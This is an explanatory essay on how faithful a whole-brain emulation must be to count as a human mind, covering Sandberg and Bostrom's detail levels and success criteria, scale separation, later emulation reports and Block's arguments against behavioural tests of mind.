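# How faithful a whole-brain emulation must be to count as a human mind

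## What whole-brain emulation is and what it is meant to preserve

Whole-brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is the proposal to copy a particular brain into a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model that goes through the same internal causes and effects as the original, so that the running model behaves much as the brain's owner would have. Most technical work goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford University roadmap that sets out the scanning, software and computing power required.

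Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Any emulation will leave something out, because no practical scan records everything in a brain and no practical computer could track it all. The question is how much it can leave out before it stops being a human mind, stops being the person who was scanned, or stops caring about what that person cared about.

### The brain in a few terms

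A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells on branching fibres and sends its own signal along another fibre. This signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that the neuron fires when its inputs push its voltage past a threshold. At a synapse, one neuron passes its signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses vary in strength and kind, so the same spike may push one neighbour towards firing and hold another back. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

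A connectome leaves out much that affects behaviour. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that change how groups of neurons respond, which is one reason a hungry animal and a fed one react differently to the same smell. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, nourish and insulate neurons and also influence their signalling, though it is unsettled how much of that influence a model needs to include. A brain learns through plasticity, which means changes in its neurons and their connections. A model without plasticity could react to events and perhaps recall the past, but events would have no lasting effect on it.

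### From a preserved brain to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan assumes that builders could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. If the parts and the rules were right, running the emulation would produce thought.

The work starts with a dead brain, which laboratory staff fix chemically to hold its structure in place and then cut into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). This destroys the brain, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, treat the destruction as inherent to mapping a brain's wiring at the scale of synapses. Electron microscopes then photograph the slices. The images must resolve details of around 5 nanometres because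 the thinnest nerve fibres measure about 50 nanometres or less across. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). A newer technique, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer to swell the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses. It also preserves labels on particular proteins, most of which electron microscopy cannot show.

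Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost per neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But the largest human sample imaged at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

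A complete wiring map cannot be run as a model until the modeller gives every synapse a strength and every neuron its electrical properties. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, report that researchers usually cannot infer these parameters from structure alone. Synapses that look alike may behave differently, and an electron-microscope image may not show whether a synapse is working or silent. Recording the brain's activity before death would help, but many different sets of parameters can produce the same recorded activity, and no existing method captures the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once.

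Kording and colleagues propose to learn the translation instead. Researchers would measure how synapses and cells in small pieces of tissue respond to controlled disturbances, image the molecules in the same pieces, and train a machine-learning system to predict the responses from the images. The system could then estimate parameters for a brain that nobody had recorded, and how uncertain each estimate is. The paired measurements needed for training do not yet exist at scale. Even if the system worked well, a snapshot of dead tissue would not reveal the neuromodulatory state the brain was in at the time, which bears on any claim to have copied a person.

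The last step is to run the model, which needs something to sense and something to move. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a working loop between a simulated fruit fly body and a brain model of about 140,000 neurons. When the simulated fly touches virtual sugar, the software activates the model's taste neurons. The brain model computes 15 milliseconds of response, a few of its output neurons steer the body for the next 15 milliseconds, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses. A human emulation would need a far richer version of this loop.

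### Simulation and emulation

In ordinary speech the two words are close to synonyms. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them with a small piece of mathematics. They describe a system by its state *x*, which covers everything about its present condition that affects what it does next, and by two rules:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

*O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

The update rule *f* takes the present input *I* and the present state and gives the state at the next moment. The readout *g* turns the state into an output *O*. For a brain, *I* would be the signals from the senses, *x* the condition of all the neurons and synapses, *f* the biology that carries one moment into the next, and *O* the commands to the muscles. A second system has its own state *X*, update rule *F* and readout *G*. It simulates the first if, from a closely matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within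 some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* once the states have been relabelled one for one. (The roadmap's formula actually puts its tolerance on the gap between the states, while its wording speaks of outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues, who adopt the distinction, follow the wording.)

A push-button lamp illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation. The lamp has two states, on and off, and each press flips it. A second device counts the presses and lights up whenever the count is odd. The two will always light up and go dark together, but the second device only simulates the lamp. It has endlessly many states, one for each possible count, so no relabelling of them can turn its rule into the lamp's. A third device stores the letter A or B and swaps one for the other at each press. It has no "on" or "off", but it emulates the lamp because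 each of its states leads to the next just as the lamp's do.

Computer emulators work on the same principle. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* gives the example of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer. A modern program can recreate its instruction set and timing well enough to run its old software unmodified. The program copies what the processor and memory do with stored information but does not model the voltages in the chips. This works because engineers designed the machine so that its logic would not depend on small electrical variations. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the level of detail needed also depends on the purpose, since reproducing an analogue video effect might require modelling the electronics. No engineer designed the brain, and it is an open question whether it has scale separation, meaning a level below which the details stop mattering.

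Under a strict reading of the definition, no brain could be emulated. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the outputs are unrelated, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. But brains are also noisy, and a person put back in exactly the same situation would not do exactly the same thing. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, which a model passes if its errors are smaller than this natural variation, so that it does something the original might have done. The noise floor is the amount by which a brain or person would differ from itself on such a repeat, and it would be unreasonable to require an emulation to match the original more closely than that.

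Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to show why the distinction between a behavioural copy and an emulation matters. The model is a behavioural copy because it acts like a particular person without copying the workings of that person's brain. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

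Eon Systems' simulated fruit fly shows how easily lifelike behavior can be mistaken for emulation. When the company released its video in March 2026, its chief executive seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation objected that the simulated body had its own routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model only switched on, and that a random signal could have made the same body look like a fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* recounts that, within weeks, researchers had used a network based on a worm's connectome to drive a digital fly's body. In the formula's terms, an elaborate readout *G* can produce the right outputs from the wrong *F*, which Sandberg and Bostrom's definition excludes. Eon Systems concedes much of this in its own account, where it describes controllers trained to imitate real flies and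 warns against reading the result as proof that wiring alone is enough.

Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation at all. They treat its faithfulness, or fidelity, as a separate quantity, to be measured by comparing the model with the living brain.

### What exists in December 2026

Several groups have run models the size of a human brain, but none of these models is an emulation of one. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated about five minutes of activity in 86 billion model neurons, at 1/120 of real speed. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its own members, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have since simulated 86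 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their model also starts from MRI data, and to save memory the program regenerates synapses from a formula while it runs, so those synapses hold no record of what anybody learned.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and Feng and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of the whole mouse cortex with 9 million. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, said that existing mouse models cover certain regions, such as 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex, and estimated that human emulation was a few decades away. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes a coarse-grained model of a mouse brain as feasible in five years. The fly model remains the main example of emulation. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (December 2026) still leads with it, and notes that it cannot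 form a memory. No existing model of any animal has everything that Schons argues any serious emulation needs: the wiring, the relevant non-neuronal cells and modulatory chemicals, an accurate model of neural activity, and plasticity.

### A human mind, the same person, the same values

If someone builds a human emulation, people may mean different things when they ask whether it worked. They may be asking whether it has a human mind, which requires that it has experiences and that its mind is of the human kind. Whether it has experiences depends on which theory of consciousness is right. They may instead be asking whether it is the same person, so that someone about to be scanned could expect to wake up as the emulation. Or they may be asking whether it has the same values, so that it cares about what the person cared about and its values would change with new experience as the person's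 would have. If emulations ever replaced biological people, whether humanity had survived or had died out and left something similar behind would depend on the answers.

An emulation can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that Ruth, a retired schoolteacher, has her brain scanned, and the scan misses whatever stored the memories of her own life. The emulation gets bored, laughs at jokes, and cares as much as she did about honesty and about children, but it remembers no pupil, no marriage and no childhood. It has a fair claim to be a human mind with Ruth's values and a much weaker claim to be Ruth. Suppose instead that the memories survive but the model gets her dopamine system slightly wrong, so that the emulation recalls every pupil and feels nothing for any of them. Many people would say that this is still Ruth, as they would of someone after a brain injury, although it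 no longer wants what she wanted. Those who think a person's identity lies in her character would disagree. A behavioural copy trained on her letters might go on arguing for her causes without having a mind at all.

Researchers have written little about such cases in the technical literature, mostly by choice. The 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap avoided questions of mind, identity and ethics, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. Sandberg and Bostrom do define a "mind emulation" as one detailed and correct enough to produce the experience that goes with a mind, and a "person emulation" as one that does so for one particular mind. Their success criteria include conscious experience and personal identity, but not values.

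## The levels of detail and the tests of success in the emulation roadmap

In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom grade emulations on two scales. The first is how finely the model represents the brain, with eleven levels of detail from 1 (coarsest) to 11 (finest). The second is what the finished model achieves, with nine success criteria numbered from 1a to 6c. The two sets of numbers are unrelated, so a model at detail level 4 may or may not meet success criterion 4. In technical terms, the question of how much an emulation can leave out is how fine a model has to be to meet a given criterion.

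### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala, a neuroscientist, proposed the list of levels at the 2007 workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. From detail level 4 to 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds something smaller. The last two columns give Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of what emulating a human brain in real time would require.

| Detail level | What the model represents | Storage, 2008 estimate (terabytes) | Processing, 2008 estimate (operations a second) |
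|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI programs | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Each region as one module, with the wiring typical of the species | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3. Analogue network populations | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Adds spikes, each neuron's firing properties and the changing state of synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
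| 5. Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and the effects of neuromodulators | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the chemicals of metabolism | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Adds the ways in which proteins fit together | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
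| 9. Distribution of complexes | Adds where in the cell they sit, and the cell's internal geometry | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | Adds the position and random movement of each molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | unknown | unknown |

A model at detail level 2 uses wiring common to the whole species, so it would be the same for Ruth, the retired schoolteacher in the earlier example, as for her neighbour. Models first represent single spikes at detail level 4. At detail level 5, they also divide each neuron into compartments, which are short segments with their own voltages and ion channels. The 2008 estimate allows about 10,000 compartments per neuron, enough to follow a signal along every branch.

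The coarse levels take little computing power to run but are hard to specify. Physicists understand basic mechanics well, but nobody can write down everything that a region of the brain computes. A model at detail level 10 would need an immense amount of simple information, such as the type and position of every molecule, while a model at level 1 would need a small amount of very complicated information, namely the content of the person's mental processes. At level 11, the obstacle may be the limit quantum physics places on what a scan can measure, rather than computing power.

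### What the levels would cost to run

The processing figures come from multiplying three guesses: how many things the model tracks, how many operations each update takes, and how many updates a second of brain time requires. At detail level 5, 10¹⁵ compartments at 1,000 operations each and 10,000 updates a second come to 10²² operations per second of brain time. Storage hardly rises between detail levels 4 and 5, because a compartment needs only about ten numbers, but processing rises ten-thousandfold. Sandberg and Bostrom call the estimates "quite debatable" and accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Their total for detail level 4 is a tenth of the product of the inputs they list for it.

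Sandberg has called the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap that he has seen. Zanichelli and colleagues work out the computing requirements for two cases. In the less demanding case, each neuron is a single unit that sums its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a fixed threshold, which is roughly detail level 4. In the more demanding case, each neuron has five compartments with explicit ion channels, and its synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds with use. This is a simplified version of detail level 5, with five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000. Many modellers think that two to five are enough to capture how a neuron's branches and its cell body affect each other.

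Schons, who led the 2025 project, estimates that a simple model neuron needs 1 to 10 million operations a second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and 90 to 9,000 terabytes, which is consistent with the 2008 figures for detail level 4. He estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. For the five-compartment version, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 GPUs when they wrote.

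The roadmap's price forecasts have been less accurate. On the more optimistic of its two trends, $1 million would have bought enough processing power for detail level 4 by 2019. The more cautious trend gave 2042. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues use as a reference point, does reach 10¹⁸ operations a second and has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, but such machines typically cost around $600 million. Brain models could use cheaper, less precise arithmetic. Moving data is a harder problem for them, because processing power has tripled every two years or so, while the capacity of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold over the same interval.

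Neither of the 2025 cases includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term plasticity, so an emulation within these budgets could not form new memories. A model also needs measurements, which affordable hardware does not supply. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same project, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier and says that which brain structures are essential is still an open question.

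### Nine tests of success

The lowest success criteria concern data. Criterion 1a is a parts list, an inventory of all the brain's objects of a certain size with their properties and interactions. Criterion 1b is a complete three-dimensional scan, and criterion 2 combines the two into a database of one brain's components. Sandberg and Bostrom treat these as milestones rather than emulations, since nothing is running yet. Criterion 3 is the first that a running model can meet. The model must produce a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep or the patterns of wakefulness, but it need not do anything useful.

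Success criterion 4, the "species generic" emulation, is much harder to meet. The model must show the full range of human behaviour and learning ability, but it does not have to resemble any particular person. An emulation made from Ruth's scan would pass if it could learn Portuguese, take offence and get over it, even if it was like nobody who had ever lived. The learning requirement excludes any model whose connections stay fixed, including both cases in the 2025 estimates.

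An emulation meets success criterion 5 if its activity is characteristic of one particular brain, and more similar to that brain's activity than to any other's. Sandberg and Bostrom add that it should keep most of the original's memories and skills. For an animal, they suggest that people who knew the animal should be able to recognise the emulation. Because the test is comparative, how close the match must be depends on how much brains differ from one another, which makes it a poor guide to personal identity. An emulation can also meet one part of the criterion and fail the other. The emulation of Ruth that lost all memory of her own life might still be more similar to her brain than to anyone else's, but it would not have kept most of her memories.

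The three criteria numbered 6 concern society, consciousness and identity. An emulation meets success criterion 6a, the social one, if it can fill some human role, for example by doing everything that a certain job involves, and other people accept it in that role. In the most demanding case, it would pass a personalised Turing test, in which people who know Ruth question both her and the emulation and cannot tell whose answers they are getting. In the roadmap's table, this criterion is also called "person emulation". That is confusing, because the main text reserves the phrase for an emulation that has a mind, and success criterion 6a does not require one.

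Success criterion 6b requires the emulation to have subjective experiences of the same kind that the original brain would have had, and so to be conscious in the way a normal human being is. This presupposes multiple realisability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Success criterion 6c requires the emulation to continue the original person, either as literally the same individual or as a surviving successor. Sandberg and Bostrom express this in terms of self-concern. If Ruth learned before her scan that the emulation would be in pain next year, success criterion 6c would make it rational for her to dread the pain as her own, beyond any sympathy she might feel for a stranger.

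Sandberg and Bostrom define these three criteria but do not examine them. They describe the criteria as poorly understood and hard to turn into practical tests, and say they included them only for completeness. They also say it is not obvious how the three relate to one another, or whether an emulation that met success criteria 4 and 5 would also meet them. They say they stop at success criterion 5 because of the difficulty of consciousness. That explains the omission of success criterion 6b, and perhaps 6c, but hardly 6a, which an employer could test for and which they themselves say needs no strong metaphysical assumptions.

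The success criteria only partly match the three things people may want from an emulation. To count as a human mind, an emulation would have to meet criteria 4 and 6b. Criterion 6c concerns whether it is the same person, and criterion 5 is a measurable stand-in for that. No criterion covers values, so an emulation that remembered all of Ruth's pupils but felt nothing for any of them might pass criterion 5 as written, since it would have most of her memories and skills.

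Enough detail would settle most of these questions. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly suffice, even if the mind depends on quantum effects, provided that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. (Anyone who thinks that a mind needs living tissue would disagree.) They also consider an atom-for-atom physical duplicate, which appears to meet every criterion except possibly 6c, personal identity. If even a perfect duplicate might not be the same person, a finer scan would not remove the doubt about identity.

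### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on the assumption that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is at least one level at which accurate data about the parts is enough to meet the higher success criteria, without modelling anything finer. Such a level requires what they call "scale separation". When two sets of processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed, the larger or slower set can become independent of the details of the smaller or faster one.

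Some systems can be predicted at a large scale without simulating their small-scale parts. In a laser, huge numbers of atoms exchange energy with an oscillating electromagnetic field, which produces the laser's modes, patterns of light that grow or die away. A physicist can predict the modes accurately with equations that leave out the atoms. Digital computers also have this property, which is why a Commodore 64 emulator can copy the bits without simulating the electricity. But in a turbulent fluid, large and small eddies continually affect each other, with no gap in scale between them, and Sandberg and Bostrom think the large-scale flow can't be predicted without simulating the small scale as well.

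The roadmap does not express the condition in symbols, but its own notation is enough to do so. As before, *x* is the brain's state, *f* its update rule and *I* the input. Let *c*(*x*) be a coarser description that keeps some features, such as spikes and synaptic strengths, and drops the rest. Scale separation holds at that level if there is a rule *F* such that

*c*(*f*(*I*, *x*)) ≈ *F*(*I*, *c*(*x*))

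for every state the brain gets into, with errors below the noise floor. In words, it makes no real difference whether one lets the brain run for a moment and then describes it coarsely, or describes it coarsely first and runs the model. If the condition fails, two brains with the same coarse description can go on to do different things because of something the description left out. No rule *F* can then be right about both.

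This is why Sandberg and Bostrom say that proving there is no cut-off would show that whole-brain emulation is infeasible. A model at any practical scale would leave out smaller-scale processes that affect the ones it included. It might still usefully simulate particular phenomena, but it could not reproduce the brain's causes and effects. That would require modelling everything, which at detail level 10 takes 10⁴³ operations a second, the combined speed of several trillion trillion El Capitan supercomputers.

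The roadmap suggests a few places where a cut-off might lie. At the synapse, a simple model of how signals change its strength might replace the detailed chemistry. At a finer level, a model might track concentrations instead of individual molecules. The roadmap considers it less likely that a model could use minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex, as its smallest units. It cites an experiment that supports this doubt, in which Houweling and Brecht found in 2008 that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. A model that averaged over groups of neurons would lose that effect. The result is compatible with a cut-off at the level of the neuron or below.

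The assumption is also weaker than it looks, because Sandberg and Bostrom require only that data at the cut-off be sufficient for "one or more of the higher criteria". A brain could therefore have one cut-off for typical human behaviour and another, much finer one for an individual's traits or for conscious experience. A project that stopped at the first would produce a person of some kind, but not Ruth. Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers to find the cut-offs by trial and error, comparing models at several resolutions with the tissue they represent.

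### What the workshop expected

In 2007 there was little evidence of that kind, so Sandberg and Bostrom report an informal poll of the workshop's participants on the resolution that emulation would need. The consensus appeared to be detail levels 4 to 6. Two people were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, although mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers had learned what they could safely leave out. The group also agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

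The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap names thirteen participants in its acknowledgements but does not say how many chose each level. It also does not record which success criterion they had in mind, which could easily have affected their answers. Fiala, for example, thought an emulation would need at least detail level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, but probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical signals inside cells, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to its computations. Other participants put the minimum for individuality at level 5. If Fiala was right, a spiking network might be recognisably Ruth's and still compute some things differently from her brain.

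The poll nevertheless led Sandberg and Bostrom to concentrate on detail levels 4 to 6 in the rest of the roadmap, though they allow that finer levels may prove necessary.

### Koene's criticism

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, was at the workshop and came to think that the report had missed the central problem. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that those involved largely agreed it was not a roadmap, because it contained no concrete plan for achieving an emulation. It dealt almost entirely with acquiring data about structure and left out system identification, which means working out what an unknown system does by studying how its outputs depend on its inputs.

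Koene's example of how to do this was Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Berger represented the tissue's function with a Volterra expansion, a mathematical series that predicts a system's output from its recent inputs taken one at a time, then in pairs, then in larger combinations. The series does not model ion channels or proteins. Koene proposed breaking the whole brain into small pieces and treating each similarly, as a "black box" whose function researchers identify by measurement.

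On this approach the level of detail is partly a choice, because the modeller decides where to draw the boxes and which signals count. A computer chip produces heat as well as voltages, but someone modelling what it computes would leave out the heat. So, as Koene told Muehlhauser, we can't say how much detail is needed until we say what would count as a satisfactory emulation. Muehlhauser had anticipated this and asked only about success criterion 6a, to leave aside consciousness and personal identity.

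Koene suspected that an emulation would mix levels of detail. Most of it might work with the timing and patterns of spikes, while some parts would include finer detail, such as the types of synaptic receptor. He also distinguished the detail in the running model from the detail in the research behind it. Scientists would have to study proteins thoroughly in representative pieces of tissue, but would probably not have to map them throughout anyone's brain.

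Asked whether he accepted scale separation, he answered "Yes-ish". He also told Muehlhauser that brains have several ways of staying predictable: neurons fire in bursts, many cells carry the same message, and rhythms coordinate their activity, which helps brain regions communicate reliably. This gives some support to scale separation, because signals with that much redundancy should survive small errors in the parts. It is less clear that the argument extends to slower processes such as learning, where a small chemical difference could leave a lasting change.

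The criticism is mostly fair. Sandberg and Bostrom do list as a main uncertainty how much of a component's function can be deduced from a scan, and one of their milestones is to demonstrate such a deduction. They also allow different levels of detail in different parts of the brain. But they offer no general method for deducing function from structure, and seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues still described this as unsolved.

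### The 2025 "minimal brain emulation"

Zanichelli and colleagues replace the single scale of detail levels with seven dimensions, each with its own grades. They use these to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must include for them to call it an emulation rather than a simulation. The table below compares the coarsest grade on each dimension with the grade in the row labelled "minimal brain emulation".

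| Dimension | Coarsest grade | Row labelled "minimal brain emulation" |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | A complete and accurate connectome with verified synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | Diverse types, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including the growth and pruning of connections |
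| Neuron model | Units that do not spike, as in most AI | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster |

Rating models on separate dimensions makes it easier to describe existing ones, which are much more detailed in some respects than in others. The 2024 fruit fly model that Schons describes has the exact wiring of the whole brain, which puts it near the top for connectivity, but it divides connections only into excitatory and inhibitory ones, and it cannot learn. On the roadmap's scale, both this model and a randomly wired network of the same size would be spiking networks at detail level 4.

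The right-hand column is demanding for a minimum. The roadmap places compartments at detail level 5 but updates every microsecond at level 9, and none of its eleven levels mentions glia or the growth of new connections. The models behind the 2025 computing estimates would fall well short of this minimum. Zanichelli and colleagues are more lenient about how much of the brain a model must include, counting it as "whole brain" if it has at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons. That share is a poor measure of how much of a person is present. About 69 billion of a human being's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, so a model could lack half the cortex and still qualify.

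Meeting the minimum on all seven dimensions would not make a model faithful. The dimensions describe what kinds of parts and processes a model contains, and it can contain all of them with the wrong values. If a builder gave Ruth's emulation the right wiring, the right cell types and a full set of neuromodulators, but misjudged the strength of most of her synapses, the model would still be an emulation by this definition and might not behave like Ruth or anyone else. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness separately.

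A model can also predict well without being an emulation. In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were watching films. The network could then predict how individual neurons would respond to new images. It contained no map of the connections between the mouse's neurons, so it would get the lowest score for connectivity no matter how accurate its predictions were.

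Zanichelli and colleagues also grade a model's outputs on four scales, one of which, "personality-defining characteristics", runs from no traits to a complete profile. They don't develop the subject further because their preface excludes questions of consciousness and of preserving personality. Their chapter on humans does say that research on human brains may eventually reveal whether emulations that preserve personality are feasible. If the answer comes from that research, the first people to be scanned will have to decide whether to go ahead without knowing if their personality can be preserved.

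## The view that matching a person's behaviour is enough

On the view that only behaviour matters, a copy succeeds if it acts as the person would have acted in any situation. How it produces that behaviour is an engineering question, so the roadmap's levels of detail are irrelevant to whether it succeeds. A behavioural copy would be as good as an emulation, and its makers would need neither a brain scan nor a theory of which parts of the brain matter.

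### Why behaviour might be enough

Nobody has ever observed another person's experience. Ruth's daughter believes her mother has a mind because Ruth answers questions, winces, remembers birthdays and changes the subject when she is embarrassed. The daughter has never looked at her mother's neurons, and if a surgeon told her they were unusual, she would not doubt that Ruth was conscious. She also recognises Ruth on the telephone by her voice, memories and reactions. Suppose a copy of Ruth does all of this for years and the daughter never notices a difference. The copy has then passed the only test anyone ever applied to Ruth. A critic who still says it has no mind, or is not Ruth, is asking more of it than of any human being.

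Requiring more than matching behaviour may also be prejudiced. The philosopher Ned Block, who opposes the behavioural view, sets out this worry fairly in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines Martians who behave just as people do, trading with us, writing for our journals and making films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians had been unintelligent all along. He also quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who went further. Dummett thought that a robot which behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language would have as much right as a human speaker to be credited with understanding it.

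The comparison with other people has a weak point, though, because Ruth's daughter does not rely on behaviour alone. She also knows that her mother has a brain and body much like her own, and that her own wincing usually goes with pain. If an engineer has trained a system to wince when Ruth would have winced, the training is enough to explain the wince. The copy might still feel something, but its wince is weaker evidence of pain than Ruth's.

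Friends are also unreliable judges. Block's example is ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so a sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Judges can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style is a little mechanical.

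Block wanted to attack the strongest version of the view, so he removed the judge. He defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" because a paralysed person, or someone playing dumb, is able to reply sensibly but doesn't. The equivalent for a copy of Ruth is the capacity to respond to anything as she might have responded, with errors below the noise floor. This standard is much harder to meet than success criterion 6a, which only requires a copy to satisfy people who ask whatever occurs to them.

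### Ways to build a behavioural copy

In the simplest method, a developer collects a person's letters, emails, recordings and interviews, then either trains a language model further on them or supplies them as background whenever the model answers. The model has already learned a lot about how people in general write and reason, and the records make it write and reason more like that person.

One proposal for "lo-fi" (low-fidelity) uploading would upload a mouse without first understanding how its brain works. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that holds workshops on emerging technologies, has hosted the proposal. Researchers would record the mouse's whole life on video and audio, then infer the structure of an artificial neural network from the recordings, using software that can calculate how a small change in any setting would affect the fit. The plan also includes a virtual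 twin of the mouse and a scan of its connectome, with high-resolution scanning only where it helps most. The goal is functional equivalence, meaning that the twin does what the mouse does. The scan would provide more data for reaching that goal, but the network need not copy the brain part by part.

Catalin Mitelut, a neuroscientist at New York University and the University of Basel, has proposed building similar models from precise recordings of both behaviour and neural activity. To do this, he has recorded rodents behaving naturally for weeks at a time. He also suggests a "Turing test for agency" to check whether a model captures the animal's natural behaviour accurately enough.

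A third approach trains AI systems on recordings from human brains. The essay *WBE and DRL* gathers examples, such as using eye-tracking data to teach a network which parts of a scene matter. It also sketches a general procedure. Researchers would show the same images to many people while recording their brain activity. They would then adjust the network slightly so that its internal activity better matches one person's recordings, and repeat this with the next person. Over many rounds, the network should learn what the brains have in common. The essay is explicit that this would imitate an average brain and would not upload anyone in particular. If it worked, the result might have some claim to being a human kind of mind, but not to being Ruth.

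In practice, researchers often train a model on many individuals and then adjust it to particular ones. *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* describes a model trained on recordings from 83 animals making the same kind of visual decision. The model learned by filling in hidden parts of the neural or behavioural data. After researchers adjusted it to new animals, it predicted their neural activity from behaviour, and their behaviour from neural activity, better than other large models did. The Kempner Institute's *Forecasting the Brain* describes a model with a similar purpose, trained across individuals to forecast activity throughout the brain.

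Starting with a model of a population is sensible because the individual's records then have to supply only what makes that person different. But it also makes it easy to mistake a good model of the average member for a good copy of the individual. A model trained on what retired schoolteachers usually say will often be right about Ruth, a retired schoolteacher, before it is trained on any of her letters.

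### Block's lookup table

Block argues against the behavioural view by describing a machine that would pass every conversational test but, he thinks, would plainly have no intelligence.

1. English has a finite number of words, and two people can type only so many sentences in an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
2. In some of these conversations, every remark by one of the parties is a sensible reply to what came before. A large and clever team with plenty of time and money could in principle list them all. To make the replies convincing, the team might give the answers of some definite person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
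3. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types out the fourth, and so on for the hour.
4. Whatever the judge types, the machine has a sensible reply. It therefore has the capacity that the behavioural view identifies with intelligence.
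5. But the machine only matches strings of letters. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.
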